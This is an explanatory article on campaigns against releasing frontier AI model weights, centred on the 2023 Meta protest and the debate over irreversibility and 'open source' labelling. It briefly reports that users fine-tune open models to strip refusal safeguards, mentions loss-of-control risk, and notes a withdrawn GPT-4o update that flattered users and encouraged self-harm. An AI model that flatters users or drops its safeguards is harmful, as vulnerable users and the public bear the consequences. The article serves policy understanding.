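# Pause and stop campaigns against releasing the weights of frontier AI models

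## What is weight release, and which groups have campaigned against it?

Pause and stop campaigns are organised efforts to halt, by law or treaty, the development of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The campaigns began in 2023, and PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI and StopAI have done most of the campaigning. A narrower, secondary target is weight release, which means putting a finished model on the internet for anyone to download, as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have done. Some campaigners have opposed weight release by name, most visibly in a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023. Others, without mentioning it, have asked for rules that would prevent it.

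### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the others. During training, the developer feeds the network text and adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next words well. *What is “Open” AI?* (Sexton, 2024) gives lay readers the example of "lions and tigers and bears", which brings up "oh my". A large model has billions or trillions of weights, and reading through them teaches a person almost nothing, but anyone who runs them has a working copy of the model. The weights matter so much because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, and whoever downloads them gets the product of that spending without paying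 for it.

Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private. Customers use the models through a website or an app, or connect their own programs through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. In either case, the model runs on machines that the developer controls. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further for their own purposes, but the weights stay on the developer's machines.

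OpenAI used that control in January 2024 to shut down Dean.Bot, a chatbot that two entrepreneurs had built on ChatGPT to imitate the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI decided that the bot broke its rule against political campaigning. If the pair had built it on Meta's Llama 2, Sexton points out, Meta could have kept the bot off Facebook and Instagram but could not have shut it down, because the bot would have needed nothing from Meta to run.

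### The quarrel over "open source"

Meta calls its Llama models open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term for software, has objected since Llama 2. That definition forbids licences from discriminating against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* objects to new restrictions in the Llama 3 series, including one that shut out people in the European Union, and calls the practice "open washing".

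A second objection is that Meta publishes Llama's weights and the code for running them but not the training code, so recipients can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Because of both the licence and the missing code, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* prefers the term "open-weight", which means only that the weights are available for download.

The looser usage was common on every side of the argument, though. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, used "open-sourcing" to mean making a model's architecture and weights freely available, and campaigners used the term in the same way. Demands from those years to ban "open source" AI were nearly always demands to ban the release of weights.

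### The two facts underneath the campaigns

Nobody can recall published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own machines, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which users were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI had no equivalent way to withdraw that model. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies on private disks.

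A cautious developer should consider that it can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back weights it has already released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of the problem. This position is somewhat more credible because one of the framework's two partners is Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself.

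People who hold the weights can also remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a user running a private copy can leave them off. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues report that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's protections, and that a defence can at best make the work onerous. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident.

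Few specialists dispute either fact, but they disagree about how much follows from them. Open weights let researchers examine a model directly, let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data in-house, and let people who could never afford to train a model adapt one to their own language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that for models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk. It also describes the test that many defenders of openness favour, "marginal risk", which is how much a release adds to the danger from models and tools that people already have. But under that test, many small additions, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

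Tse and colleagues add two qualifications that matter for the campaigners. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes serious hardware and expertise, so the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors. They also leave loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them closed. Loss of control is what the campaign groups fear most. The two facts therefore support a case about misuse fairly directly, but a case about human extinction needs further argument.

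### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put a job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The name echoes a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI's *About Us* page says the group started with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and was coordinating demonstrations in thirteen countries a year later. National chapters now run their own campaigns, including in Nigeria, Czechia and Australia. Maxime Fournes is chief executive of PauseAI's international body, and Meindertsma chairs its board.

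PauseAI was a movement before it had a legal entity. PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives 13 February 2024 as the founding date of Stichting PauseAI, a Dutch foundation with charitable tax status. The foundation's plan for 2026 is to recruit and train volunteers, inform the public, research policy and organise protests. PauseAI's rule is that all of this must be legal.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Holly Elmore, who has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, founded it after reading the same open letter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, she describes an approach that "wasn't being tried". PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, so it may lobby only within limits. It spends much of its effort preparing constituents to press their representatives for a pause, and reports 194 meetings with lawmakers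 so far.

StopAI, which usually writes its name as two words, began with a quarrel over tactics in PauseAI, where Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were active and wanted to break the law peacefully to get attention. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two started StopAI in San Francisco in 2024, and a press release from Stop AI (2025) lists a third co-founder, Derek Allen. The group calls itself a non-violent civil resistance organisation, and its proposal mentions no registered legal entity. It is best known for blockades. In October 2024 an organiser explained in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that members would block OpenAI's gate, accept arrest, and return when released.

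In February 2025, members of the group chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, served a two-week sentence in 2026. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* describes Kaufmyn as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

StopAI co-founder Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). His co-founder, Kirchner, disappeared that November after allegedly assaulting another leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. StopAI says it removed both men in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. By April 2026 it had five co-leaders.

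ControlAI was founded in 2023, holds no demonstrations and is the most professional of the groups, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy. ControlAI's *About Us* lists Andrea Miotti as founder and chief executive, and Leahy now directs its American work. Leahy has himself worked on open models. He rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 as a student in 2019 and later co-founded EleutherAI, a research collective known for publishing language models.

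In Britain, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits because it has no shareholders. In the United States, it is a 501(c)(4), which can lobby much more freely than a charity can. Its staff draft bills and brief legislators, and ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. It has also paid for publicity, at first with a blimp over the 2023 AI Safety Summit and more recently through YouTube creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had together drawn about 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

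### "Pause" and "stop"

Pause and stop campaigns differ on whether a ban should ever end. PauseAI (2024) wants no training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until developers know how to build them safely and the public can keep them under democratic control. StopAI wants a permanent ban on AI that is smarter than people because, it argues, no experiment could ever show that such a system would stay safe forever.

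In practice, the gap between a pause and a stop is narrower than it sounds, because PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may have no solution and says that training should never resume in that case. The groups differ more over existing models. PauseAI's main demand concerns future training runs, whereas Stop AI wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level. That would be feasible for a model held only on a company's own servers, but not for one that strangers have been downloading for two years, because their copies cannot be recalled.

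ControlAI calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. It declines to support some other restrictions on the industry, such as moratoriums on data centres, so neither "pause" nor "stop" describes its position exactly.

### Explicit demands and implied restrictions

A group's position on building AI does not settle its position on weight release. A group can explicitly demand limits on weight release, or it can propose a broader rule that would prevent some releases without naming them. Stop AI explicitly asks governments to "Ban the open-source proliferation of large AI models", citing the website of the Meta protest. ControlAI insists that no one should build superintelligence, which would also prevent the release of its weights. Under that rule, developers could still publish the weights of any weaker model.

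People can oppose releasing model weights without supporting a halt to development, or the reverse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argued that developers should keep some future models closed, at least at first, but its argument did not depend on halting their development. A legislator who endorses a ban on superintelligence has not taken a position on releasing Llama's weights. Support for such a ban is therefore poor evidence of support for restricting weight release.

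The two bans would also affect different companies. A ban on weight release would bind Meta, DeepSeek and Z.AI but not closed services such as Claude, which is why defenders of open models tend to ask who profits from the warning. Sexton observed in 2024 that the leading developers who call open models extremely dangerous sell closed ones. A ban on building superintelligence would give those developers no such advantage, since it would bind them too.

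## What did the protesters outside Meta ask for in September 2023?

The protesters asked Meta to stop publishing the weights of its language models. They also made two less specific demands, about risk and responsibility, and dropped a fourth shortly before the event. Only about 25 people came, but the protest is the clearest case of a campaign against weight release itself, because its demands did not include a pause in AI development.

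### From LLaMA to Llama 2

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, and shared the weights with AI researchers. Training such a model typically took hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars, according to a New York Times article that NZ Herald reprinted.

Within weeks somebody posted the weights publicly online. Guzman (2023) cited the news site Vice as saying this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta said it would continue its open research regardless. That summer US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company to demand answers. GZERO Media quotes their complaint that Meta appeared to have put "a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors" with little forethought.

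Meta's next release, Llama 2, was more open. Meta published it on 18 July 2023, free for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, described licence terms that shut out Meta's largest competitors. Meta (2023) also published a statement of support that lists investors such as Reid Hoffman and Paul Graham alongside academics.

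Meta released Llama 2 in more than one version. One was trained to refuse harmful requests, but the base model was not, so users who wanted a model without safeguards didn't need to remove them. Meta also said it would keep releasing weights, and protesters targeted the company more for this promise than for anything Llama 2 could do.

### The protest

Elmore (2023) announced the protest ten days ahead in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. It would start at 4 pm on a Friday at Meta's San Francisco office, 250 Howard Street.

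PauseAI did not organise the protest, although Holly Elmore, who ran it, now runs PauseAI US. She had not yet incorporated PauseAI US, and PauseAI marks the date "not officially PauseAI" in its list of past protests. The participants called themselves "concerned citizens" in the press release, which insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) reproduced. A few weeks later, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, the pseudonymous host jacobjacob introduced Elmore as an "independent AI Pause organizer". She had previously worked at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, and had never run a protest.

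She chose the time so that the group could talk to employees on their way home, and described the plan as "peaceful and conversational". One forum commenter asked whether any of Meta's AI researchers worked in that building, but commenters never settled the question. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, recalled that when protesters once stood outside a firm where he worked, management emailed the staff to suggest using a side door, and he did.

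Before the protest, Elmore wrote in the comments under *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* that a turnout of "even 12 or less" would be a success if the group learned from it and got into the news. She noted that PauseAI's previous protests had each drawn fewer than ten people, and that Wired and the Guardian had covered the group anyway. When the interviewer in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* later guessed that ten people had stood outside Meta, she corrected him, saying there had been 25. That is the organiser's own count, and nobody seems to have published another.

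One banner read "Don't open source doomsday", according to DailyAI. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, carried a sign that said only "Careful Now", partly because he wasn't sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully endorse. The group also built a website that quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, playing down the dangers of open release. Elmore, who spoke to the press for the group, called releasing weights "a dangerous policy" and expected it to become more dangerous as the models improved.

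Matthew Barnett wrote in the forum thread that he intended to attend the protest even though he was "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now". He didn't think the existing Llama models were dangerous, but he expected that continued releases would eventually give terrorists a model they could use. He thought a single biological attack would probably cancel all the good that Meta's openness had done. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, took Barnett's support as a sign that opposition to open-sourcing frontier AI could draw a broader coalition than a pause could.

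### What Meta would have had to do

Elmore's announcement listed three demands, with no deadline and no definition of the models they covered.

Only one of the protesters' demands, "Stop irreversible proliferation of model weights," had a clear test for compliance. Meta would have had to withhold the weights of its next models and offer the models, if at all, through its own service, as OpenAI and Google did. It could have done almost nothing about Llama 2, which people had been downloading since July.

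The scope of the demand is less clear. In their press release, the protesters asked Meta to stop publishing the weights of its AI models, with no exceptions. Taken literally, that includes a small model no more capable than dozens already in circulation. But the reasoning in the announcement focused on the "even more advanced models" that Meta had yet to release. Richard Ngo, the most persistent critic in the forum thread, urged Elmore to say plainly that she was protesting against the policy because of what future models might do. She replied that the current models were unsafe too, which started a dispute about accuracy that continued after the protest.

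The protesters also called for "responsible release", which seems to imply that some kinds of release would have satisfied them. The obvious candidate was Meta's approach in February 2023, when it offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers. That would have technically met a demand about public release, but the weights leaked within weeks, and leaked weights are as hard to recall as published ones.

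Elmore's statement in the press release suggests another possibility. She wanted AI regulated "like we regulate pharmaceuticals or airplanes", with safety established before release. Under such a rule, a developer could publish weights once it had shown them to be safe. But a safety test for downloadable weights has to cover whatever users might turn the model into by fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues, writing more than two years later, still judged that enough fine-tuning defeats any model's protections. For highly capable models, the rule would therefore have been nearly a ban on releasing weights. Only a government could have granted this demand, because Meta could have adopted the standard voluntarily but couldn't have regulated its competitors.

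Complying would probably have cost Meta little in direct sales. Meta executives said that autumn that they aimed to keep the models free and gain an advantage from products built on them, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Says There's Been No Downside To Sharing AI Technology*. Meta would have lost more in influence. According to Fortune (2026), the Llama family gave Meta influence over the wider AI ecosystem even while rivals earned more by selling access.

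The demand to "take AI risks seriously" was much vaguer. The press release suggests that Elmore was thinking of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who by her account had said he wasn't worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI, even AI at or above the human level. A retraction from LeCun would have been one way to comply. But Meta could also have replied that it already took the risks seriously, since it had red-teamed Llama 2 (had testers try to provoke harmful outputs) and attached an acceptable-use policy. The protesters named no test that Meta had to run and no result that would oblige it to hold a model back, so a company could nominally satisfy this demand and still publish weights.

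The announcement doesn't specify whether "Take responsibility for harms caused by your AIs" meant accepting legal liability, compensating victims or simply admitting fault. The press release indicates which harms the group had in mind. Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT and director of the advocacy group StakeOut.AI, said in it that people were already using widely released models to make non-consensual pornography, hateful content and graphic violence. He expected Llama 2 and its successors to make fraud and propaganda far easier.

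This kind of liability would have been an odd burden for a company that publishes weights. Meta would have had to pay for harms caused by people running private copies, whom it could neither watch nor stop, and often nobody could have shown which model produced a given fake image or scam email. A company that seriously expected to pay for such harms would have a strong reason to stop releasing weights, so this demand, if it had been enforceable, would have had much the same effect as the demand about proliferation.

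### The demand that Elmore dropped

The original announcement had a fourth point: "Stop free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community." It cited the Open Source Initiative's objection that Llama had never been open source.

The protesters' objection to Meta calling Llama open source was sound, but it fit poorly with the rest of their message. Meta could have met it by dropping the label and changing nothing else, which would have made no one safer. Or it could have made the label accurate by lifting the restrictions in Llama's licence and publishing more of what went into the model, which is the opposite of what the protesters wanted. Ngo called the point "a grab-bag accusation" and feared that a headline writer would pick it out. Tyler Johnston disagreed with Ngo about how precise a protest needs to be, but he agreed with him here and thought the message pointed in the wrong direction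 altogether.

In her defence, Elmore said that people think well of "open source" because of the history of open-source software, and that Meta was benefiting from a reputation it hadn't earned. She said that weights are not software and that the licence terms were arguably anti-competitive. Ben West supported her with an analogy. If Meta claimed that its models cured cancer, he said, people could fairly object to the claim even if the policy they preferred would cure even less cancer. Byrnes answered that Meta might then say "OK you win" and start actually curing cancer, and onlookers would be baffled when the same protesters came back a week later and said that this had made things worse.

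An honest complaint about a label can sound like a request for more of what the label names. Elmore came to agree, conceding on 27 September that the point was "maybe too subtle for a protest" and writing the next day that "we ended up removing it where we could".

In the dialogue with Miles, she said she had thought the shortened message, "Meta, don't share your model weights", was simple, and was astonished that it confused people. Someone on Twitter implied that she was racist, reasoning that she must be claiming foreign companies couldn't build models as powerful as Meta's. She found the open-source machine-learning community "pretty nasty".

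### What Meta and its defenders said

Meta does not appear to have answered the protesters in public. The closest thing to a reply came from LeCun a month later. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and "massive corporate lobbying", and warned that their success would leave a few companies in control of AI. The protesters on Howard Street had no competing model to sell, so the accusation does not fit them, but the warning is relevant to their request. If Meta had complied and nobody else had released the weights of comparable models, a handful of firms would have controlled access to the strongest ones.

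At the event Bloomberg reported on, LeCun also said there was "really no commercial downside" to sharing the models. That may well have been true, but the protesters were complaining about harm to people outside Meta.

The most substantial press report came from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which contrasted the protest with the view that openness is the only way to ensure trust in AI. Its opening paragraph, preserved in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, says Meta released Llama 2 "without any restrictions", although the licence did contain some. DailyAI similarly reported the defenders' argument that openness democratises the technology and earns trust through transparency, and ended by doubting that control by a select few would be better.

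The trust argument and the protesters' argument are mostly about different things. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model by examining its weights, but if they discover something alarming, they can't get back the copies people have already downloaded.

Meanwhile, developers liked Llama 2. Two weeks after the protest, Barr (2023) called the model a huge hit in *Meta made its Llama 2 AI model open-source because 'Zuck has balls'* and quoted Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, who admired Zuckerberg for taking a big risk.

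Elmore told The Inside View that she had expected much less press interest and almost couldn't handle it all. She suspected that many of the journalists already had things they wanted to say about Meta and that the protest gave them an opportunity to say them. A demand that a particular company stop doing something is also easier to write about than a plea to governments.

### Later protests

Nobody seems to have held a second protest against Meta over releasing model weights. PauseAI's list of protests, which runs to February 2024, includes no others at a Meta office.

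Elmore told Miles that she felt good about the pause message but had found the message at Meta more complex to convey than she expected, which may be why she didn't repeat that protest. Her next event, on 21 October 2023 in a San Francisco park, was one of seven around the world timed for the British government's AI Safety Summit. It drew less press than the group had hoped, and she concluded that a company made a better target than a summit. She picked OpenAI, where PauseAI lists a protest on 12 February 2024. One commenter on the announcement of the Meta protest had already argued for a similar change of target, because three other companies were racing harder towards superhuman AI and Meta, though dismissive, lagged behind them.

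Crowds have since protested outside Meta over other issues. On 3 April 2025, around 100 authors protested at its London headquarters, saying Meta had stolen their books to train its models, according to The Star's *Authors hold London protest against Meta for 'stealing' work to train AI* (2025). On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026), whose British chapter co-organised the march, says the central demand was that chief executives publicly commit to supporting a pause. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that a speaker outside Meta asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology giants to protect their jobs, data and children.

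The following month, a group called Stop the AI Race planned rallies in San Francisco at the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (SFist, 2026), again to ask for a conditional pause. By then, PauseAI had been aiming its protests at summits and at frontier development generally for more than two years.

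## How did the campaigners explain the danger, and was the message accurate?

The campaigners were right about how weight release works but careless in describing how dangerous the released models were. They said that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards, and both claims have held up well. Their main claim in 2023, that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe", was true only in a weaker sense than most readers would have assumed. The campaigns have since shifted their focus from weights to the claim that superintelligence could kill everyone, which is much harder to check.

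### "Once model weights are released, they cannot be recalled"

Elmore made this argument in the press release that insideHPC reproduced. With its unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Nobody can take back published weights.
2. People may learn only after the release that a model is dangerous.
3. A sufficiently capable model could do more harm than all the good that comes from publishing it.
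4. So developers should not publish the weights of such models.

The protesters put most of their effort into step 1, that released weights can't be recalled, which needed the least argument. A chemistry textbook can't be recalled either, so whether a release is dangerous depends on step 3, how much harm the model could do. Llama 2 is still in circulation, but few people would bother to recall it even if they could, because much stronger models are now free to download.

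Defenders of open weights value them because nobody can recall them. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and that they might decide whether people end up as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Manohar Paluri, a vice president at Meta, made a similar case at a Fortune conference, calling it "ridiculous" to imagine a world that closes off AI and has "an API for intelligence" (Fortune, 2024).

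PauseAI shares the fear of concentrated power. Its proposal describes superintelligence as too powerful for any single company or country to control, and calls for strong democratic control over it. That is a coherent answer from a group that would halt the closed developers too. The protesters outside Meta couldn't give it, because their demands would have left OpenAI and Google free to carry on. They were also making much the same argument as one of Meta's competitors. Two months before the protest, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, had told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", as Tech Policy Press reported in 2026.

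Withholding weights may also only delay the spread of models this capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which has long warned about extinction from AI and does not favor open release, told a US government agency that it expected better hardware and algorithms to let more developers train and share models as capable as the closed frontier models of the day. A delay could still be valuable if people used it to prepare. But if MIRI is right, a campaign against release alone can't prevent that spread in the long run, and anyone worried enough about the models has a reason to try to limit training instead.

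Alexander would rather wait. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, but he thinks the first serious attacks will be survivable and will frighten governments into a ban. Attackers would keep the models they already had, but the ban would stop later, stronger releases. Alexander expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. He admits that the time between these stages could be so short that nobody attempts an attack during it, which would leave governments without a warning.

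### "Not safe if anyone can remove the safety measures"

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusal training and filters. The developer's tests of the finished product therefore reveal little about what the public has received, and a model that is acceptable behind an API may be unacceptable as a download. This is probably the campaigners' best argument, because it explains why they objected to Meta's policy and not to chatbots in general.

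Elmore got a detail wrong at first. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, pointed out that the base version of Llama 2 had no safety measures to remove. "I actually did not realize they released the base model," she replied, and promised to change her wording. The press release covers both versions. The correction helped her case, although another commenter thought the refined version was arguably more dangerous because users can steer it more easily towards a particular goal.

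Removing a model's safeguards only matters if the model can do something dangerous. In their press release, the protesters wrote that researchers had found that language models could scale up phishing campaigns, suggest cyberattacks, synthesise dangerous chemicals and help plan biological attacks. The protesters didn't show that Llama 2 could do any of this better than a search engine. In the thread under Elmore's announcement, Gerald Monroe wrote that he suspected a model with no training data from real laboratories would help a bioterrorist no more than Google would. He asked whether he was "badly wrong somewhere", but nobody in the thread answered.

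Supporters of open weights reply that if strangers can strip a model's safeguards, they can also study the model and build better safeguards. New America's *Responsible Use* makes this case for Llama, quoting an open letter that called relying only on tight proprietary control "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It calls for giving a broader range of security experts and developers access. The companies behind a July 2026 industry letter went further and, according to Amodei, asserted that broad access to AI capabilities helps defenders more than attackers.

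Elmore rejected this kind of reasoning in 2023, saying that new technology shouldn't create "a Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI". She gave no reason to think that the good AI would lose, but Amodei gave one in his response to the industry letter, which Anthropic published. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. A software company can send its customers a patch within days, so the defenders' reply is more convincing for hacking than for biology. Amodei has a commercial interest here, but he says he doesn't want to ban open-weight models as a category and would base each release decision on rigorous testing.

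The argument about safeguards has become stronger since 2023. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity had shrunk during 2026, according to *Import AI 465* (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Users who removed the safeguards from Llama 2 gained little compared with those who now do the same to GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, two of the open models that the institute singled out.

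### Weapons or software?

The word "proliferation" comes from nuclear arms control, and the banner that DailyAI reported, "Don't open source doomsday", made a similar comparison. The campaigners don't seem to have ever explained it. Presumably they reasoned that governments restrict who can hold enriched uranium because one holder could kill thousands of people, and that a capable enough model would give its holder comparable power. The good record of open-source software would then not show that releasing such a model was safe, because ordinary software was never that dangerous. Matthew Barnett came closest to this argument when he wrote in the forum thread that the ratio of benefit to harm seemed "much different" for AI than for traditional software.

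Defenders of open weights prefer the comparison with open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of July 2026, opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s and points out that open-source software now supports most of the internet and is used by the US military. The argument is serious because people could have objected in the 1980s that publishing code would show attackers its security holes, and publishing it turned out well anyway.

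But weights lack some of the features that made open code work. A programmer can find a flaw by reading source code and fix it, and everyone who uses the program can install the fix. Nobody can find a flaw in a model by reading its billions of numbers. Researchers can learn a lot by experimenting on open weights, but if someone releases a safer version, the users who most need it are the least likely to install it.

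The comparison with uranium also has problems, because uranium is scarce and has few uses, while weights cost almost nothing to copy and a nurse or a fraudster can use the same file. A ban on weights would therefore deprive the public of much more than a ban on private uranium does, and governments would find it harder to enforce.

Some defenders of releasing weights also compare models to weapons. Astral Codex Ten gives their slogan as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", which adapts an American slogan against gun control. Anyone who uses it has more or less conceded that models are weapons and is arguing about who should have them.

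Elmore's comparison with pharmaceuticals and airplanes implies that a model could be released if it passed safety tests, as some drugs are. "Proliferation" implies a different policy, in which no test would be enough, as with plutonium. The campaigners needed to say what kind of model would pass.

Some later researchers have tried to answer that question. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on how much safety a developer has demonstrated. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the Wisconsin Law Review, want to go beyond the analogy with open-source software. They argue that AI openness is neither all-or-nothing nor inherently good or evil, and that the law should address the openness of each component of a system separately.

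### Borrowed goodwill

The protesters argued that Llama doesn't meet the definition of "open source", and that by using the label Meta was benefiting from the trust that open-source software had earned.

The claim about the definition of open source has held up. The Open Source Initiative has since ruled that developers of open-source AI must publish their source code, their weights, and enough information about their training data for others to copy the model. Llama does not meet this definition because Meta does not publish its training data, according to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*. Meta answers that openness is a spectrum and that only a few models comply with the definition.

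Richard Ngo had anticipated Meta's answer in the thread under Elmore's post, where he thought Meta could reasonably claim that something closer to open source has "some proportion of the benefits of full open source". He was right that some of the benefits don't depend on the definition. For example, a hospital can keep its data in-house with Llama whether or not the licence qualifies as open source. Meta had therefore earned some, but not all, of the goodwill.

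Ngo also objected that the complaint contradicted the protest's main demand, which was for Meta to be much less open. Elmore replied that the anti-competitive licence terms undermined any claim that Meta just wanted to share tools and speed up progress. This makes the complaint about Meta's motives, and campaigners can consistently say that a company is doing something harmful and also taking undeserved credit for it.

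The complaint became a problem when campaigners turned it into a demand, because Meta could have met that demand by becoming more open. Steven Byrnes warned about this and persuaded Ben West, who had defended the complaint. Others have since used the same complaint to argue for more openness, which the protesters opposed. In August 2026, for example, Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* called for "truly open source" models.

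### "Meta's frontier AI models are fundamentally unsafe"

Elmore opened her announcement with this sentence, and the longest argument in the thread was about whether she should have. It could mean at least three things: that Meta's existing models might already be causing harm, that its future models might be catastrophic, or that no safeguard on a model with published weights can be relied on. The next sentence of the announcement, about removing safety measures, supports the third reading. But that reading applies to every open-weight model, including those too weak to hurt anybody, and few readers would call a harmless model fundamentally unsafe.

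The word "frontier" was also questionable. A LessWrong commenter observed that Meta's public models trailed the leading ones, and so doubted that releasing them made the world less safe.

Ngo objected mainly that the protesters blurred present and future dangers. He thought the current models were far less dangerous than the systems that most people in AI safety worry about. Because "current models are not dangerous yet" was one of the main reasons people gave for ignoring AI safety, he wanted the protesters to be especially clear about what they meant. He also expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm. He argued that if campaigners called them unsafe and nothing terrible happened, every proposal to reduce extinction risk in five or ten years would follow a record of false alarms. He called the use of "unsafe" in two senses a "motte and bailey", which means advancing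 a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe "for the things they can be used for" and that future releases would be less safe. She also asked Ngo how much he expected protests to characterise the AI safety community, and why that mattered to him. Greg Colbourn compared the protests to those over climate change, which he thought had not made the scientists look like alarmists.

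Tyler Johnston gave the fullest defence of loose wording. He doubted that most of the public would distinguish "this company's models are unsafe" from "this company's policy on models is unsafe", since both come across as "this company's AI work is bad". He argued that this impression is enough to create pressure, and that precision becomes important later, in legislative work and talks with companies. Johnston had worked in animal advocacy, where he said protests with vague messages had helped win nuanced policies. He added that if the campaigners ignored present harms, journalists might accuse them of using extinction as a distraction.

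Another commenter, simeon_c, doubted that any social movement's confidence had ever matched the evidence. He guessed that alarmism had helped the climate movement even though it left parts of society with mistaken beliefs. He asked whether anyone knew of research on the question, but nobody in the thread supplied any.

The day after the protest, a commenter called orthonormal sided with Ngo but raised a different worry. Orthonormal said polls suggested that many voters would listen to the extinction argument if campaigners made it. If campaigners talked about moderate harms instead, governments might pass laws that prevented those harms but did nothing about extinction. Johnston replied that he saw the approach as building a coalition rather than hiding the concern about extinction. People worried about copyright and people worried about extinction could both support rules barring a company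 from deploying a model until it met a long list of safety criteria, similar to the rules for nuclear power plants.

Ngo was right about the sentence. The best evidence is that a LessWrong reader had to ask, in cruder terms, whether the protest was about chatbots using slurs or about a superintelligence turning everyone into paperclips. Elmore replied that reducing proliferation might address almost all AI harms, "but my motivating concern is x-risk", meaning existential risk. Her own movement also agreed with Ngo on the facts. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that current models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either.

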